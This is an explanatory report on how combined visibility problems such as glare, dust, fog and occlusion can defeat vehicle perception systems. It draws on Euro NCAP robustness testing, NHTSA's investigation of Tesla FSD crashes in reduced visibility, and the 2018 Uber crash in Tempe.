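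Other layers concern perception and include rain, fog, dirt, darkness, glare, roadside clutter and changes to the objects that hide a pedestrian. For these, Euro NCAP relies mainly on manufacturers' own data. It plans no track tests for rain, fog or low sun. In those conditions, manufacturers have to show only that the function remains available, and some loss of performance is acceptable. A braking system can be available in low sun and still miss a particular pedestrian, so this evidence is of little use for assessing compound failures.

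Some combinations do arise when a layer is added to an already difficult scenario. The low-sun layer applies to all daytime scenarios, which should include one where a child runs out from behind parked cars. That would cover glare combined with occlusion, as in the street example, but only through the manufacturer's data.

A clearer case is the headlamp-glare layer, which Euro NCAP can check on the track. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) describes a pedestrian crossing a streetlit road at night while an oncoming car is stopped 1.5 to 2.5 metres beyond her path with its low beams on. The test therefore combines darkness, glare and a vehicle behind the pedestrian. The same document includes the stopped car as a separate clutter test without headlamp glare, and Euro NCAP also has a standard night test. Running all of these tests on one car, along with a night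 test in which the stopped car has its lights off, would help to show whether a failure depended on the glare.

Palao and colleagues found in early research that a parked car, a few traffic cones or a partly hidden pedestrian could sharply reduce braking in some cars that did well in the standard test. They describe this work as exploratory and qualitative. They acknowledge that the programme is not fully independent because it relies on manufacturers' data, and that a car with limited robustness can still get a good overall rating. For 2029 and later, Euro NCAP aims to assess cars over large combinations of speeds, positions and headings, and could then add lighting and weather.

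### Tesla crashes in reduced visibility

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating crashes in poor visibility involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a camera-only driver assistance system that the driver must supervise. Most public information about the investigation comes from two short NHTSA summaries with the same title. One closed the first stage of the investigation (NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026)), and the other opened the next.

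| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2021 | Tesla begins to drop radar and introduces degradation detection |
| 28 November 2023 | A crash with FSD in use kills one person |
| 27 June 2024 | Tesla submits its report of the fatal crash to NHTSA |
| 28 June 2024 | Tesla begins work on an update to degradation detection |
| 17 October 2024 | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation of about 2.4 million vehicles, citing four crashes |
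| 18 March 2026 | NHTSA upgrades it to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million vehicles, citing nine crashes |
| 2 July 2026 | NHTSA sends Tesla a further information request, due on 12 August |

Degradation detection identifies when a sensor is no longer reliable and warns the driver or limits the system. It matters more in a camera-only car, which has no backup sensor. NHTSA suspects that Tesla's version fails to detect poor visibility or to warn drivers in time.

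In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. At 65 mph a car covers 29 metres a second, so a driver warned one second before impact has almost no time to brake. Tesla's answers also revealed more crashes in similar surroundings where the warning came late or not at all. In each of those, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

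If FSD loses a vehicle it was already following, it may have deleted the track after a run of missed detections, as in the shadow-and-glare example. If it never detected the vehicle, there was no track to delete, so a sequence of perturbations is a less likely explanation. NHTSA does not give the number of crashes of each type.

According to Tesla's own analysis, the update to degradation detection might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it. In March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it, and was concerned about both the original and updated versions. It also planned to analyse six more recent incidents.

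Tesla said on an April 2025 earnings call that another development, which it calls direct photon counting, eliminates the degradation that glare causes. Processing the sensor's readings differently could preserve detail that ordinary image processing discards, but it cannot recover light that dust or fog kept from reaching the camera. NHTSA has asked Tesla for test results in reduced visibility and for its view on whether the feature would have helped in each crash.

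### What NHTSA asked Tesla in July 2026

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) requires Tesla to report how long each step takes when poor visibility makes FSD hand over to the driver. For every kind of poor visibility that triggers a handover, Tesla must give the time from when the obstruction first comes into view to when the system recognises it, from recognition to a decision and an alert, and from the alert to the handover. A delay at any step leaves the driver less time to react.

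In the letter, NHTSA also asks what studies supported Tesla's 2024 change to the "FSD Degraded" alert, which turned it from red to yellow and removed its chime. A system could recognise glare promptly and still fail if the driver doesn't notice the warning.

Making degradation detection more sensitive reduces misses but increases false alarms, as does lowering a detector's confidence threshold. NHTSA has requested counts of correct and incorrect results for two versions of Tesla's degradation detection function, and details of any changes intended to reduce false braking in poor visibility.

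Degradation detection could also fail when perturbations combine. Tesla's method is not public, but an invented example shows how this could happen. A function scores glare and dust separately from 0 to 1 and warns the driver when either score reaches 0.5. Moderate glare and thin dust might each score 0.3 and, alone, leave the vehicle ahead visible. Together they might hide it, because dust scatters sunlight across the image, yet neither score would trigger a warning. A function that estimates how far the camera can see, whatever the cause of poor visibility, would avoid this problem.

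Answers to NHTSA's questions would not necessarily reveal such a weakness. The agency asks how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and how accurately it measures their relative speed. It lists these conditions separately and does not ask about glare in fog or smoke, so full answers would cover clear conditions and each of the others alone, but not combinations of them.

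The same limitation applies to the crashes. NHTSA describes the conditions as "glare, fog, and airborne dust", but none of the three documents gives the conditions in each of the nine crashes. The published record does not establish whether any crash involved two of these conditions, either at once or in sequence.

NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility could also hide combinations of conditions. It covers conditions that the car cannot clear, and according to a footnote, wipers and headlights may clear ordinary rain and darkness. A crash in low sun on a wet road could therefore be recorded as a glare crash, even if reflections from the water made the glare much worse.

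The investigation still appeared to be open on 5 December 2026. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026) described it as continuing, although the article carries a note that AI generated it from public information. An engineering analysis typically comes before a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. A recall would show that NHTSA or Tesla considered the warnings defective, but not whether any crash needed more than one perturbation.

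### Tempe and the loss of motion history

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to develop automated driving killed a 49-year-old woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The system detected her repeatedly but failed to predict her movement. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The table combines those findings with press accounts of the board's documents.

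| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | Radar detects the woman, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| The next few seconds | The classification switches between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object |
| 1.5 seconds | She is partly in the car's lane; the system treats her as stationary and plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 seconds | The system recognises that a collision is imminent |
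| 0.02 seconds | The operator begins to steer, at 39 mph |

At 39 mph, a car travels about 98 metres in 5.6 seconds. The formula from the NIST stop-sign tests gives a stopping distance of about 38 metres on a dry road, including a one-second reaction time. Detection therefore came early enough for the car to stop, but only about 21 metres remained when the system recognised the emergency.

Repeated reclassification of the pedestrian used up the intervening time. *Blind Spot*, an account of the investigation, reports that the system restarted tracking each time it reclassified her, so it lacked the earlier positions that would have shown her moving across the road. The NTSB concluded that the system "was unable to correctly predict the path of the detected object" (quoted in Streetsblog USA, 2019). The system also had no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

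This is a sequential perception failure because each change of classification left the system less prepared for the next few frames. It is closely related to track deletion, although the software discarded the history while the sensors were still detecting her. A single change might have been harmless if the system had kept one classification long enough to establish her movement.

The Tempe crash is not evidence of a compound failure due to glare, shadow or occlusion, because nothing in the timeline suggests that one perturbation hid the pedestrian and another then prevented recovery. The system also had lidar and radar, which work in the dark. The crash shows that extra sensors do not help much if the software discards their earlier measurements.

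Perception only partly explains the crash. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and it criticised Uber's safety procedures and supervision of operators. Newer trackers can keep an object's motion history when its label changes, so the design of Uber's tracker is mainly of historical interest.

### What a crash record leaves out

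The Tempe crash is unusual because the car recorded its software's perception output at each moment. Most crash records contain much less. A police report or manufacturer's form may list low sun and dust, but it describes only the drive in which both were present, with no matching drives under one condition or neither for comparison.

Crash records also omit the drives that ended safely. If 100,000 cars drove through low sun and dust without trouble and one crashed, the combination may be no more dangerous than glare alone. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model, but not by visibility. Those figures could help estimate FSD's overall crash rate, but not how much each condition adds to the risk.

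Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying all relevant crashes, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. If a company searches its records for drives in which the car detected poor visibility, it will miss those in which detection failed. A combination of two mild perturbations could be especially easy to miss, because neither might be strong enough to be labelled.

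Time-stamped logs could fill many of these gaps. To reconstruct a sequence, investigators would need:

- the original camera frames, with exposure time and gain,
- every detection and its confidence score, including those below the threshold,
- the time at which the tracker created, confirmed or deleted each track,
- the output of degradation detection and the time of each alert,
- the car's position, speed and planned path.

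NHTSA has requested data, including video, vehicle logs, alert times and the planned path, for every relevant crash in which FSD was in use during the 15 seconds before impact. The request also covers any other data on how FSD detected and responded to objects, which could include tracks and confidence scores. The time and location of each crash would let investigators calculate the sun's direction and look up the weather. Fifteen seconds is long enough to include a tunnel exit, a burst of glare and a cloud of dust in succession, but a slow build-up of dirt on a lens would need a longer recording.

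In a hypothetical crash, the log shows that low sun saturated the image from 6 to 5 seconds before impact and that the tracker deleted its track of the vehicle ahead during that second. Dust then kept the detector from finding the vehicle again until it was too late. This order suggests a compound failure, but the log alone doesn't prove it, because the dust might have been thick enough to cause the crash without any glare.

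Investigators could test this by running the same software on edited versions of the recording. In one version they would replace the saturated frames and keep the dust, in another they would keep the glare and remove the dust, and in a third they would remove both. If the tracker kept the vehicle or recovered it in time in every version except the original, the perception failure would have required both the glare and the dust. The edits would have to be realistic, which is difficult because saturated pixels contain no detail to restore. Recordings from other cars at the same place could help fill in the missing parts.

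Replaying a recording is still an open-loop test. It can show that the tracker would have kept tracking the vehicle ahead, but not how early the car would have braked or whether the driver would have responded to a warning. To answer those questions, engineers would have to rebuild the crash in a closed-loop simulator or on a test track and run the same four conditions.
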